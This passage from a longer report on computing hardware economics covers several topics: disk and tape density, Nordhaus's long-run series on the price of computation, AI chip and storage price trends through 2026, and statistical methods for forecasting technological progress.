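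Seagate's laboratory demonstrations have reached about 7 terabytes per disk, or 4 terabits per square inch, according to Trantham's chart, which is 1.6 times what Seagate ships. A demonstration usually involves one head and one disk and has to work only long enough for someone to measure it, while a product has to work for years, on both sides of every platter, and the factory must be able to make millions of heads.

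Past demonstrations give some idea of the delay:

| Density | Laboratory | On sale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 gigabits | 1994 | by 1999 |
| 421 gigabits | September 2006 | by early 2012 |
| 1 terabit | March 2012 | April 2014 |

The first of these came from Kryder's research centre, and eWeek's *Seagate Claims HDD Storage Capacity Record* (2006) reported the second. The last row has the shortest gap between demonstration and product, but Seagate used HAMR for the demonstration and shingled perpendicular recording for the product. HAMR took about 13 years from that demonstration to reach volume production. A laboratory record is better evidence that a density is physically possible than that a particular technology will deliver it soon.

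Tape density has far more room to grow than disk density. Lantz (2024) describes a laboratory result of 317 gigabits per square inch, about 16 times the density of an LTO-10 cartridge. Because bits on tape are much larger than bits on disk, their magnetic grains are still far above the size at which heat would flip them.

Seagate plans to have disks of at least 5 terabytes ready for production by 2028 and expects disks of 10 terabytes in 2032. Without shingling, growth from 4 terabytes in 2026 would be about 12% a year for the first two years and 19% a year for the next four. Seagate recently achieved 18% in one year, but disk makers haven't sustained such a rate since the 2000s. Toshiba also expects its 100-terabyte drives in the 2030s, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Toshiba to double HDD production capacity as 30TB-class loom*.

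Demand gives Seagate a reason to pursue denser disks. It has already allocated most of its output of data-centre drives well into 2028, according to TechSpot, and denser platters let it sell more terabytes without building more factories. By the ratio used above, a 10-terabyte disk needs about 5.7 terabits per square inch, which is already within the range of 5 to 10 that Seagate gave in 2012 as the theoretical limit of HAMR. Trantham's list of ways to reach 10 terabytes per disk includes storing more than two magnetic states in one spot and arranging the grains in a regular pattern.

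## The price of computation since the nineteenth century

Price-performance is the computing performance that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. A denser disk or a faster chip improves it only if price rises less than performance. The longest series, by the economist William Nordhaus, starts around 1850 with clerks who did sums by hand. Koomey and colleagues used his speed data for their efficiency series. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001) had data on 107 devices, and the published revision, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), has 253.

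### Clerks and computers on one scale

On the 2007 scale, one unit of computer power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers by hand in 7 seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

Almost every commercial machine before the Second World War could only add, so Nordhaus compared these machines by how long they took to add and assumed that they multiplied by repeated addition. Burroughs, which made adding machines, reported in 1909 that a clerk took nine minutes to add up a long column by hand and a minute and a half with its machine, which was six times as fast. Abacus speeds depend heavily on the user. A Japanese champion who beat an American with an electric calculator in 1946 worked about 4.5 times as fast as a person with pencil and paper, but the lowest grade of abacus licence required a speed only about 10% faster than manual calculation.

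For machines that could also multiply, a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec was available:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

The formula's denominator is the average time per operation in a program with seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator increases with memory size and with the length of the words, the numbers that the machine handles in one step. For computers from the 1940s to the 1970s, Nordhaus mostly used a similar formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, who had calibrated it on real programs. For later computers he used benchmarks such as SPEC. The VAX-11/780 of 1978 scores about 150 million.

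Errors could build up when several measures are joined, so Nordhaus checked the result on a Dell computer. It did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. Moravec's formula rates it at 470 billion times manual speed and the joined series at 410 billion, which is close for a series covering a century and a half. However, the average operation takes 16 seconds by hand and 0.35 nanoseconds on the Dell, which makes the Dell 46 billion times as fast. The remaining factor of ten in Moravec's result must come from the credit his formula gives for memory and word length.

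Growth estimates also vary by benchmark over shorter periods. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew 86% a year in Nordhaus's data but 68% a year on WorldBench, a set of everyday PC programs.

### From the price of a machine to the price of a calculation

A clerk's time has an hourly price, but a computer has a purchase price. To compare them, Nordhaus converted the purchase price into a yearly cost:

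capital cost per year = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate)

"Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing" (2007) assumes annual interest and depreciation rates of 10% each, and 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, before running costs such as electricity. The cost of manual calculation is the clerk's wage. A million seconds of manual work takes 278 hours and costs $458 in 2006 prices, which implies a wage of $1.65 an hour. By 2006 a computer could do the same work for about $0.00000000006.

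The assumed depreciation rate was 30% in the 2001 draft, 20% in 2002 and 10% in 2007. Lowering it from 30% to 10% halves the capital cost of every computer, which makes computers cheaper relative to clerks but hardly changes the growth rate from one computer to the next. A rate of 10% also seems too low for a product that improves so quickly. If new machines offer a fraction g more computing per dollar each year, a year-old machine has to lose g/(1 + g) of its value to compete with them. At 57% growth, that is 36% a year.

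Finally, Nordhaus removed inflation using the price index for GDP, which covers everything the economy produces. As an alternative, he divided the price of computation by wages.

| Standard | Gain from manual calculation to 2006 |
|---|---|
| Speed | 2.05 trillion |
| Computing per inflation-adjusted dollar | 7.1 trillion |
| Computing per hour's wages | 73 trillion |

The abstract gives a slightly wider range, from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion. The gain is ten times as large when measured in wages as in dollars because an hour's wages bought about ten times as much in 2006 as in 1850.

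### The break in the 1940s

Nearly all of the fall in the price of computation since the nineteenth century came after the Second World War. The best machines of the early twentieth century were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk, and they cost much more than the tools for calculating by hand. A statistical test dates the break in the trend to 1944, although the neighbouring years fit almost as well.

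Nordhaus fitted a separate slope to each decade. The published rates are slopes of the natural logarithm, and this table shows them converted to ordinary annual growth rates.

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 116 |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 |
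| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 |

The 2001 draft and the 2007 article give nearly the same average growth rate. The draft gives 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The article gives 45% a year since 1945, but this is a logarithmic rate, equal to ordinary growth of 57% a year.

The growth rates for individual decades are less certain than the long-run average. In Nordhaus's 2001 draft, progress was slowest in the 1960s, while in his 2007 regression it was slowest from 1975 to 1985. He could not explain the slowdown or date it precisely.

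Growth of 110% a year is also much faster than the 52% annual growth in processor speed in Hennessy and Patterson's data from 1986. Much of the difference probably comes from a change in the type of machine, which could happen only once. In a 2002 draft of *The Progress of Computing* by Nordhaus, the price of a typical computer fell from $40,900 in 1980 to $5,830 in 1990, in 1996 prices, because personal computers had replaced larger machines in the data.

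### Why official price indexes fell more slowly

US government statistics showed computer prices falling much more slowly than this.

| Price index | Period | Fall per year, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Official, computers and peripherals | 1990–2004 | 16% |
| Official, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 25% |
| Official, semiconductors | 1990–2004 | 40% |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1990–2002 | 44% |

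The agencies cannot rely on list prices alone, because this year's $1,000 computer is better than last year's. They use hedonic regression, which estimates how much buyers pay for each feature, and then subtract the value of any improvement from the change in price. Nordhaus objected that the features were mostly components. One official formula for desktop computers included clock speed, memory, disk size and whether the machine came with speakers, but not how fast it ran any program. The results can also vary widely with the form of the regression. In a careful study of personal computers cited in the 2001 draft, the estimated price fall for 1989 to 1992 ranged from 9.7% to 36.6% a year.

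Nordhaus thought a more important reason was that much of a computer's price pays for things other than computing. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and the Dell computer built around it cost $809. If processing makes up a quarter of a computer's value and its price falls 44% a year, while the price of everything else falls 17%, an index weighted by value falls 25% a year, which is the official figure for personal computers.

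The official semiconductor index supports this explanation, because it fell almost as fast as Nordhaus's series. The government's figure for computers may therefore be a reasonable measure of the price of the whole machine, including the screen, case and disk drive, but it poorly reflects the price of a calculation.

### Other compilations and their shared data

The research group AI Impacts gathered several long-run estimates in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made one in 2008 for a study of whether computers could simulate a human brain, using prices and speeds collected by John McCallum. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber published another in 2014, which extends an earlier series by Koh and Magee. Wikipedia listed the cheapest hardware that could reach one gigaflop/s.

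| Compilation | What a dollar buys | Years per tenfold gain | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 | Standard operations | about 5 | 55% |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Instructions | about 5 | 56% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Instructions | 5.6 | 51% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | LINPACK flop/s | 7.7 | 35% |
| Wikipedia | Flop/s | about 4 | 80% |

The three estimates for instructions or standard operations agree well, but two of them share a source. Nordhaus's 2001 draft and Koh and Magee's series both rely heavily on data that Moravec had collected for books about robots. Nordhaus wrote that Moravec's data had little documentation and some inaccuracies. For the 2001 draft, he could trace at least partial data for only 10 of the 18 earliest machines. Any remaining mistakes would appear in both series.

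Sandberg and Bostrom's result is better evidence, because their source, McCallum, does not appear to have drawn directly on Moravec. They also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, followed by faster growth. But in later versions Nordhaus replaced much of Moravec's data and took the recent machines from McCallum, so his 2007 article shares a source with Sandberg and Bostrom.

The estimates for flop/s are further apart. Over sixty years, a tenfold gain every 5.6 years produces more than 800 times as much improvement as a tenfold gain every 7.7 years. AI Impacts preferred Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 7.7 years to Wikipedia's four because Wikipedia listed only two machines from before 1990 and AI Impacts could not confirm Wikipedia's 2015 price.

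AI Impacts also suspected an error in Nordhaus's 2001 chart, where the vertical axis differs from Moravec's values by about seven orders of magnitude. The axis is probably right, because the chart apparently shows the price of using a computer for one second, while Moravec's data show the price of buying it. According to Nordhaus's 2002 draft, a typical computer of 2000 cost $2,110 and had a power of about 1,560 million units, so a buyer paid $1.35 per million. The draft gives the cost of a million units as $0.00000007. If a yearly capital cost of 30% of the purchase price is spread over 2,000 hours, using $1.35 worth of computer for one second costs $0.00000006, and running costs could account for the rest.

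### Processors and graphics chips since 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. They matched SPEC scores with the release prices of processors, so their series covers chips instead of whole computers. They used four kinds of score, because SPEC tests whole-number and floating-point arithmetic separately, and each test has one version that times a single task and another that measures how many tasks the machine completes in a given time. Scores on the second version benefit fully from extra cores.

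Coyle and Hampton's growth rates need even more care than Nordhaus's because they are slopes of base-10 logarithms printed as percentages. A published decline of 1.4% a year is really about 3%. The table gives ordinary growth rates for performance per dollar.

| | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, many tasks | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Whole numbers, single task | 29% | 15% | 6% |
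| Floating point, many tasks | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| Floating point, single task | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Average for processors | 57% | 23% | 3% |
| Graphics chips (from 2006) | – | 39% | 21% |

Processors improved by an average of 3% a year after 2015, or 9% if the single-task floating-point score is excluded. Chip shortages during the pandemic may have contributed to the slowdown, but it started before them.

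Graphics chips have improved much faster, although their growth rate is calculated from theoretical peak performance, not from running programs. An average for all computing depends on what share of it these chips do, which nobody has measured. Coyle and Hampton estimated that performance per dollar grew 4% a year after 2015 if graphics chips did 5% of the work by 2022, 21% if they did 50%, and 15% if their share was based on the TOP500.

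In Coyle and Hampton's figures, the growth rate for processors fell by more than half after 2005, and adding graphics chips to the index barely changes this. The figures therefore do not support their conclusion that progress did not slow until the mid-2010s. They also compare processors with an official price index for "other semiconductor devices", which fell only about 6% a year between 2000 and 2005. That category includes wafers and heat sinks, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the government measured processor prices correctly.

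### Buying and renting AI chips

More recent estimates for AI chips are higher. Epoch AI estimates that performance per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per dollar of launch price grew 41% a year for NVIDIA's datacenter chips from 2007 to 2025. Coyle and Hampton's 21% is for graphics chips of all kinds and is based on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so it leaves out the gains from 16-bit numbers and tensor cores.

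All of these are purchase prices. Many users rent chips by the hour, and Nordhaus's formula for capital cost shows why rents don't always change in line with purchase prices. A hypothetical chip costs $30,000 and runs for 8,000 hours a year, with interest at 10%. If new chips offer 49% more computation per dollar each year, the owner loses 33% of the chip's value annually and has to charge at least $1.61 an hour, plus power and other running costs. If progress slows to 10% a year, the chip loses only 9% of its value annually, and the minimum rent falls by more than half, to $0.72 an hour before running costs, even though the purchase price is the same.

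Hours of use matter even more. At Nordhaus's 2,000 hours a year, the same owner would have to charge $6.43 instead of $1.61. Moving work from office computers, which sit idle most of the time, to rented machines that run day and night can therefore make computation several times cheaper without better hardware, but this gain does not appear in a purchase-price series.

The price of renting a computer also depends on competition. Coyle and Hampton tracked the speed-adjusted hourly price of two common types of ordinary computer rented from Amazon between 2010 and 2022. It fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the UK market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s. A regression through those years would overstate technical progress by including price cuts that were due to competition.

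### Why denser storage need not be cheaper

The price of storage depends on density and on the cost of each square inch of disk, chip or tape:

cost per bit = cost per unit of area / bits per unit of area

Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn (2017), in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, derive the simplest case, in which the cost per unit of area stays constant. If density grows by a fraction α in a year, the new cost per bit is 1/(1 + α) of the old one. The yearly fall is therefore

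1 − 1/(1 + α) = α/(1 + α)

At a constant cost per unit of area, density growth of 41% cuts the cost per bit by 29%, and growth of 100% halves it. If the cost per unit of area rises by a fraction c while density grows by a fraction α, the cost per bit changes by a factor of (1 + c)/(1 + α), so it stays the same when area cost rises as fast as density.

The IBM survey by Lauhoff and Shahidi gives yearly changes in density and price from 2012 to 2025, which can be used to test the simple formula. The last column shows the change in area cost that would reconcile the density and price changes.

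| Medium | Density growth | Expected fall in cost per bit | Actual fall | Implied change in area cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 31% | 24% | 17% | +9% |
| Tape | 19% | 16% | 14% | +2% |
| Disk | 8.5% | 8% | 13% | −6% |

At an increase of 9% a year, the cost of a square inch of flash would have tripled in 13 years. One reason for the increase is that each extra layer of cells takes extra work. Fontana and colleagues found that flash followed the formula almost exactly from 2008 to 2016, with density rising 33% a year and cost per bit falling 25%. But in the last three of those years, cost per bit fell only 20% a year, although density grew as fast as before. They expected the problem to get worse, since chips with about 128 layers would have to go through part of the manufacturing process twice.

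Disk prices fell faster than density alone can explain. Manufacturers spread the fixed costs of a drive's motor, electronics and case over more bits when they put more platters in it. The change in cost per unit of disk area implied by IBM's density and price figures is only approximate, because the two sets of figures describe different drives.

### The floods of 2011 and the shortages of 2025–2026

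In the autumn of 2011, floods in Thailand shut factories that made a large share of the world's disk drives and their parts. The data in Fontana and colleagues cover the years on either side:

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest density (gigabits per square inch) | 530 | 635 | 750 | 750 | 900 |
| Drives shipped (millions) | 557 | 652 | 620 | 577 | 551 |
| Price per gigabyte | $0.170 | $0.100 | $0.100 | $0.100 | $0.071 |

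The price of disk storage fell by 41% in 2010 but did not fall in the next two years, although storage density rose 18% in 2011. Manufacturers shipped 12% fewer drives in 2012 than in 2010, but their revenue was 14% higher because the average price of a drive had risen from $51 to $65.

The effect was gone by 2013, when buyers paid $0.071 per gigabyte, exactly the price the formula gives if the cost per unit of area had stayed at its 2010 level. Measuring the trend from 2010 to 2012 would have shown no progress, while measuring it from 2012 to 2013 would have shown prices falling 29% a year, and both rates would have been poor measures of progress in disk technology.

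Higher demand, rather than lost production, caused the shortages of 2025 and 2026. Shanklin (2026) reported in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* that by September 2026 both hard disks and solid-state drives had doubled in price as AI data centres bought up storage. Two months later, Loynds (2026) warned in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled* that disrupted helium supplies could worsen the shortage, since large drives are filled with the gas. Disk prices had been falling by 13% a year, so a doubling cancels five years of progress. Prices doubled while storage density was growing faster than it had for a decade.

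Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast that flash contract prices would rise a further 15–20% in the fourth quarter, and DRAM prices 10–15%. Four such quarters would raise flash prices by 75–107%. Large solid-state drives for data centres have also become much more expensive relative to disks. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* puts a 30-terabyte model at $22,600, or about $750 a terabyte. In the IBM survey for 2025, flash cost between four and five times as much as disk, but that average includes the cheap flash in phones and memory cards, so only part of the difference between the two ratios is a price rise.

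Higher memory prices also make computation more expensive, because AI systems need a lot of memory. The market research firm TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that DRAM and flash will account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when their total capital spending will rise 50%. Those figures imply that capital spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, will fall by about 9% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips ends in 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices.

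## Do the data follow an exponential, and how well do they forecast?

Almost every series has changed its growth rate at least once, yet people still describe progress in computing hardware as exponential. In the early 2000s the researcher Ilkka Tuomi and the inventor Ray Kurzweil disagreed about whether that description was true.

### A strict and a loose meaning

Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, argued that Moore's law could not end because it "never was valid". Its meaning had drifted from components per chip to transistors, processor power and then computing power at a fixed cost, and he thought supporters had picked whichever version and data suited them. He also pointed to a 1979 chart on which most of Intel's recent chips lay ten to a thousand times below Moore's trend line. The chart is weak evidence against a frontier series, which tracks only the leading chips.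 The drift in meaning is a better objection, because a law with several definitions and doubling times is hard to disprove.

Kurzweil replied that two computers he had used would never have existed if Tuomi were right. One, at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second. The other, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran a billion instructions per second.

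Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, noticed that Tuomi and Kurzweil were using "exponential" differently. Tuomi used it strictly, to mean growth at a constant percentage rate. Kurzweil used it very loosely and wrongly took Tuomi to be claiming that growth had been linear.

If the older machine in Kurzweil's example cost $3 million and the newer one dates from 2003, the number of instructions per second that a dollar bought rose six-million-fold in 36 years, doubling every 1.6 years on average. But a straight line on a logarithmic axis fits any two points, so two computers are not enough to show whether the growth rate was constant.

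A longer series that looks straight on a logarithmic scale is not much better evidence of steady exponential growth. If a quantity grows 60% a year for ten years and then 15% a year for ten more, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of its yearly values still accounts for 93% of their variation.

Muehlhauser and Rieber found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially in 2014, but that the trends for memory had slowed. They quote Hennessy and Patterson's history of DRAM, whose growth rates work out as follows:

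| DRAM capacity per chip | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Fourfold every three years, for about 20 years | 59% |
| Twofold every two years, from 1998 | 41% |
| Twofold in four years, 2006–2010 | 19% |

Growth in DRAM capacity per dollar had also slowed, after being almost exactly exponential for many years. The price of SRAM fell quickly from 1980 to 1990 and more slowly afterwards. Disk prices rose after the 2011 floods in Thailand and then stayed fairly flat, which Muehlhauser and Rieber blamed on the floods. But disk density was also growing much more slowly than it had around 2000, so prices would probably have fallen more slowly even without the floods.

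Kurzweil knew that some trends had broken, including the one for clock speed. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* had extended that trend to 2016 using an industry road map from 2002, and clock speeds fell far short of the projection.

### Six series tested against an exponential

The strict claim can be tested statistically. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, did this with data that Koh and Magee had collected in 2006. There are three measures of performance, each with a second version per inflation-adjusted dollar:

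| Task | Measure | Technologies, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Information per unit of volume | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transmission | Kilobits per second | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Computation | Million instructions per second | Mechanical calculators, then computers with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. All six are frontier series, which include a value only if it improves on every earlier one, so the compilers had to find only the best technology of each period.

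Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms and concluded that all six trends were roughly exponential. But an ordinary regression assumes that the points scatter independently around the line, and here they did not: if one record was above the line, the next was likely to be above it too. Nagy and colleagues therefore used a model in which errors close together in time are correlated, so that a run of similar errors counts for less. They then compared four curves:

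| Curve | How growth behaves | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant rate | 4 |
| Power function | Can speed up or slow down smoothly | 5 |
| Double exponential | Growth rate itself grows exponentially | 5 |
| Two-piece exponential | Constant rate that changes once | 6 |

The double exponential was Kurzweil's own proposal. When growth speeds up, the power function takes the form

performance = C / (T − t)^k

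where t is the year, T a date in the future, and C and k constants. The doubling time is then about 0.69 × (T − t)/k, so it shrinks by the same amount every year. With invented values of k = 20 and T = 2050, performance doubles every 5.2 years in 1900, every 3.5 years in 1950 and every 1.7 years in 2000. In 2050 the doubling time reaches zero and performance becomes infinite.

The power function becomes an exponential when a shape parameter equals zero. In all six series, the 95% confidence interval for this parameter excluded zero and lay on the side that indicates accelerating growth, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential.

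They also rejected the single exponential in favour of the two-piece exponential, again in all six series, using a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether a more flexible curve makes the data so much more probable that chance is an unlikely explanation. The test is less convincing here because searching for the best date to bend the line will usually improve the fit somewhat, even in data with no real break. The result for the power function doesn't have this weakness.

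The data are not enough to tell which of the accelerating curves is best. Nagy and colleagues scored each curve on its fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two-piece exponential beat the power function in five of the six series, and the double exponential lost to it in four, but the differences were too small to mean much. The curves lie close together over the years with data and diverge widely after that.

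Infinite performance is impossible, so a trend that followed the power function would have to break before T. The estimates of T were too uncertain to be useful. Nagy and colleagues also warned that all their results measure how well the curves fit past data. They expected that the two-piece exponential would probably forecast badly, because a trend that has changed once can change again.

### What the later slowdowns change

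Growth since then has not sped up as the power function requires. In Nordhaus's data, computing per dollar grew fastest between 1985 and 1995, at 110% a year, and later estimates for comparable periods are all much lower, even for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* cites an estimate by Su and colleagues that the speed of graphics chips doubled every 2.4 years between 2006 and 2017, or 33% growth a year.

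This undermines the idea of steadily shrinking doubling times, but not the rejection of a constant rate. A series in which growth speeds up in the 1940s and slows in the 2000s is even less like an exponential than one that only speeds up. Repeating the test with newer data might still make the exponential look better, because the power function can bend only one way. A late slowdown could cancel an early acceleration and push the shape parameter back towards zero.

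Much of the acceleration in computation may come from a single break in the 1940s that Nordhaus found. A smooth accelerating curve will fit a series with such a break better than a straight line does, even though growth did not speed up smoothly. The acceleration in storage and transmission needs other explanations.

Using records may also have hidden the start of a slowdown. If progress stalls after the latest record, the series gains no points until somebody breaks that record. Such a series tends to end just after a jump, which makes recent growth look fast.

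Some people still expect acceleration. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends Kurzweil's chart to 2023, describes the trend since 1900 as essentially unbroken, and argues that recent doubling times of two to three years are a poor guide to the future. But a recent change is hard to detect on a chart covering more than a century. If the doubling time rises from 1.5 years to 2.5, then after fifteen years price-performance is 16 times lower than the old trend implies. On a metre-high logarithmic chart covering fifteen factors of ten, this gap is 8 centimetres, which is easy to miss among scattered points.

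AI Impacts' findings look more like exponential growth whose rate changed. Flop/s per dollar had been growing tenfold every four years, then grew more slowly, with no sign of further slowing between 2011 and 2017. A forecaster who accepts this description will use the rate since the last change, but the rate could change again.

### S-curves and steps

Bends in the trend often occur because one technology reaches its limits and another replaces it. A series of S-curves, like the six that Burg and Ausubel fitted to transistor density, can look like one long exponential.

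If each new technology raises the limit tenfold and a new one arrives every seven years, growth averages 39% a year. If the next technology is late, as HAMR disks were, and takes fourteen years to arrive, average growth over that period falls to 18%. Nobody could have predicted the delay from the earlier curves.

An S-curve is also hard to recognise while it matters most. Its growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling:

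growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − level/ceiling)

This formula uses logarithmic rates. A technology that starts at 50% a year still grows 44% a year at a tenth of its ceiling, and ordinary scatter in the data can easily hide the difference. At half the ceiling it grows 22% a year, but by then most of the doublings have already happened.

*Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) recommends treating S-curves as common patterns rather than as causes or universal laws. The paper is about how technologies such as solar and wind power spread, but the advice applies equally to performance. An S-curve fitted to past data doesn't show why a ceiling exists or when another technology will exceed it.

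Ashish Sood and colleagues proposed a model called SAW ("step and wait"), in which performance jumps, stays level for a while, and jumps again. According to *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013), a post on DSHR's Blog, the model described a wide range of technologies better than smooth curves did.

Magnetic disks were the exception, with by far the shortest waits between steps of any technology in the study. From 1971 to 2009, their density rose by an average of 35% per step, with a step every 1.25 years. The model gave overall growth of 31% a year, against 28% for a smooth exponential. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of only 1.26, so Rosenthal, who writes the blog, saw no need to change his own models of storage costs.

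Since then, disk density has looked much more like a series of steps separated by waits. At one step every 1.25 years, five or six steps should have occurred between 2017 and 2024. Density rose by a little under 40% in those seven years, about the size of one step, and then by 18% in 2025. A forecaster using a model fitted to the years before 2009 would have badly underestimated the average wait, but would at least have expected waits.

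Prices smooth out some of the steps in density, because a new drive usually starts out expensive and gets cheaper gradually. In April 2013, the cheapest 4-terabyte drive Rosenthal found in a shop cost 6.7 cents per gigabyte, while the older 3-terabyte model cost 4.3 cents.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond did not try to predict steps or breaks. They treated them as random surprises, measured how large such surprises had been in the past, and used that to put a range around each forecast. In their model, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant drift, μ, plus a random shock. The forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest value:

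forecast logarithm of cost = latest logarithm + μτ

Two things can make this forecast wrong. New shocks arrive every year and their effects are permanent, so they accumulate. The forecaster also knows μ only from the m yearly changes on record, and any mistake in it grows in proportion to τ. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the two parts add up to

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

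The square root gives the typical size of an error in the logarithm, here in multiples of K:

| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes on record | 20 on record | 40 on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

A twenty-year forecast from forty years of data is exactly as uncertain as a ten-year forecast from five years of data. A longer record hardly improves a forecast of next year's value, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the coming year's shock.

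If this model is right, an ordinary regression gives forecast ranges that are much too narrow, because they widen only with the uncertainty in the line's slope.

#### The test on past data

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting. They pretended to be in a past year, made forecasts from the data available then, and compared them with what happened. They used 53 technologies, from computer memory to beer, and based each forecast on only the six most recent yearly values. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, looking up to twenty years ahead.

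The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explained this by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next year, so that good years tend to follow good years. With a carry-over of θ, the variance becomes

K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63, the formula matched the forecast errors at nearly every horizon, but that value was chosen to fit those errors. The separate estimates for each technology averaged only about 0.25, and using that average made the forecast ranges too narrow.

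Forecasts were more accurate when they used a longer record, at least up to sixteen yearly changes. Forecasts more than about eleven years ahead tended to overestimate progress slightly, though few series were long enough to test this well.

The test probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would later stop improving. Only four of the remaining 53 are computing or electronic hardware: transistors, DRAM, disk drives and laser diodes.

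Those four also have unusually large shocks. Across all 53 technologies, K rises almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, so the fastest-improving technologies are the least predictable. DRAM has a drift of −0.45 and a K of 0.38. If its shocks are normally distributed, its price should rise in about one year in eight, even with no change in the trend.

#### An example with disk prices

Farmer and Lafond's twenty years of data on disk drives give a drift of −0.58 (prices fell 44% a year) and a K of 0.32. A forecaster in 2012 could have used these values to predict the price of disk storage in 2025, with τ = 13 and m = 19.

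1. The expected change in the logarithm is −0.58 × 13 = −7.54, so the price should fall by a factor of e^7.54, or about 1,900.
2. Without any carry-over, the variance is 0.32² × (13 + 13²/19) = 2.24.
3. A carry-over of 0.63 raises the variance to 4.07, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 2.02.
4. For a record this short, a 95% range extends 2.1 standard deviations either way, which is 4.24. The change in the logarithm should therefore lie between −3.30 and −11.78.

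Converted back from logarithms, the forecast is that disk storage will become between 27 and 130,000 times cheaper. In IBM's survey, the price fell 13% a year from 2012 to 2025, or about sixfold. Adjusting for inflation might raise that to eightfold. Both figures are far below the forecast range, even though the top of that range is almost 5,000 times the bottom.

One miss doesn't refute the method, since one in twenty outcomes should fall outside a 95% range. But the example shows that a forecast depends heavily on which years the data cover. Disk density grew unusually fast in the 1990s, and a drift estimated from those years makes any later slowdown look almost impossible. Disk industry engineers, who knew about the physical limits, made a similar mistake.

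Forecasts for transistors have done better over shorter periods. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. They calculated forecast ranges by repeatedly resampling the data, and every actual value fell inside them. But four years is a short test, and wide enough ranges would contain the actual values even if the central forecast was poor.

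Trend forecasts can also be too cautious. The same review covers a 2021 comparison of expert judgements and statistical models for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

### Time or cumulative production

All of these forecasts assume that progress depends on the passing of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed instead that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience:

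cost = a × Q^(−w)

Here Q is the total number of units ever produced, and a and w are constants. With w = 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%.

The choice matters to anyone who wants to speed up a technology, because building more of it makes it cheaper sooner if Wright's law is right, but not if progress depends only on time.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Wright's law with a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, using hindcasts for 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was only slightly worse, mainly at long horizons. Differences between technologies affected the size of the errors about ten times as much as the choice of law.

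They also tested a rule based on yearly production, which represents economies of scale rather than experience. It did worse than the others at short horizons but not badly overall. A model by Nordhaus that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison. With both variables, it could fit chance patterns in the data that did not recur.

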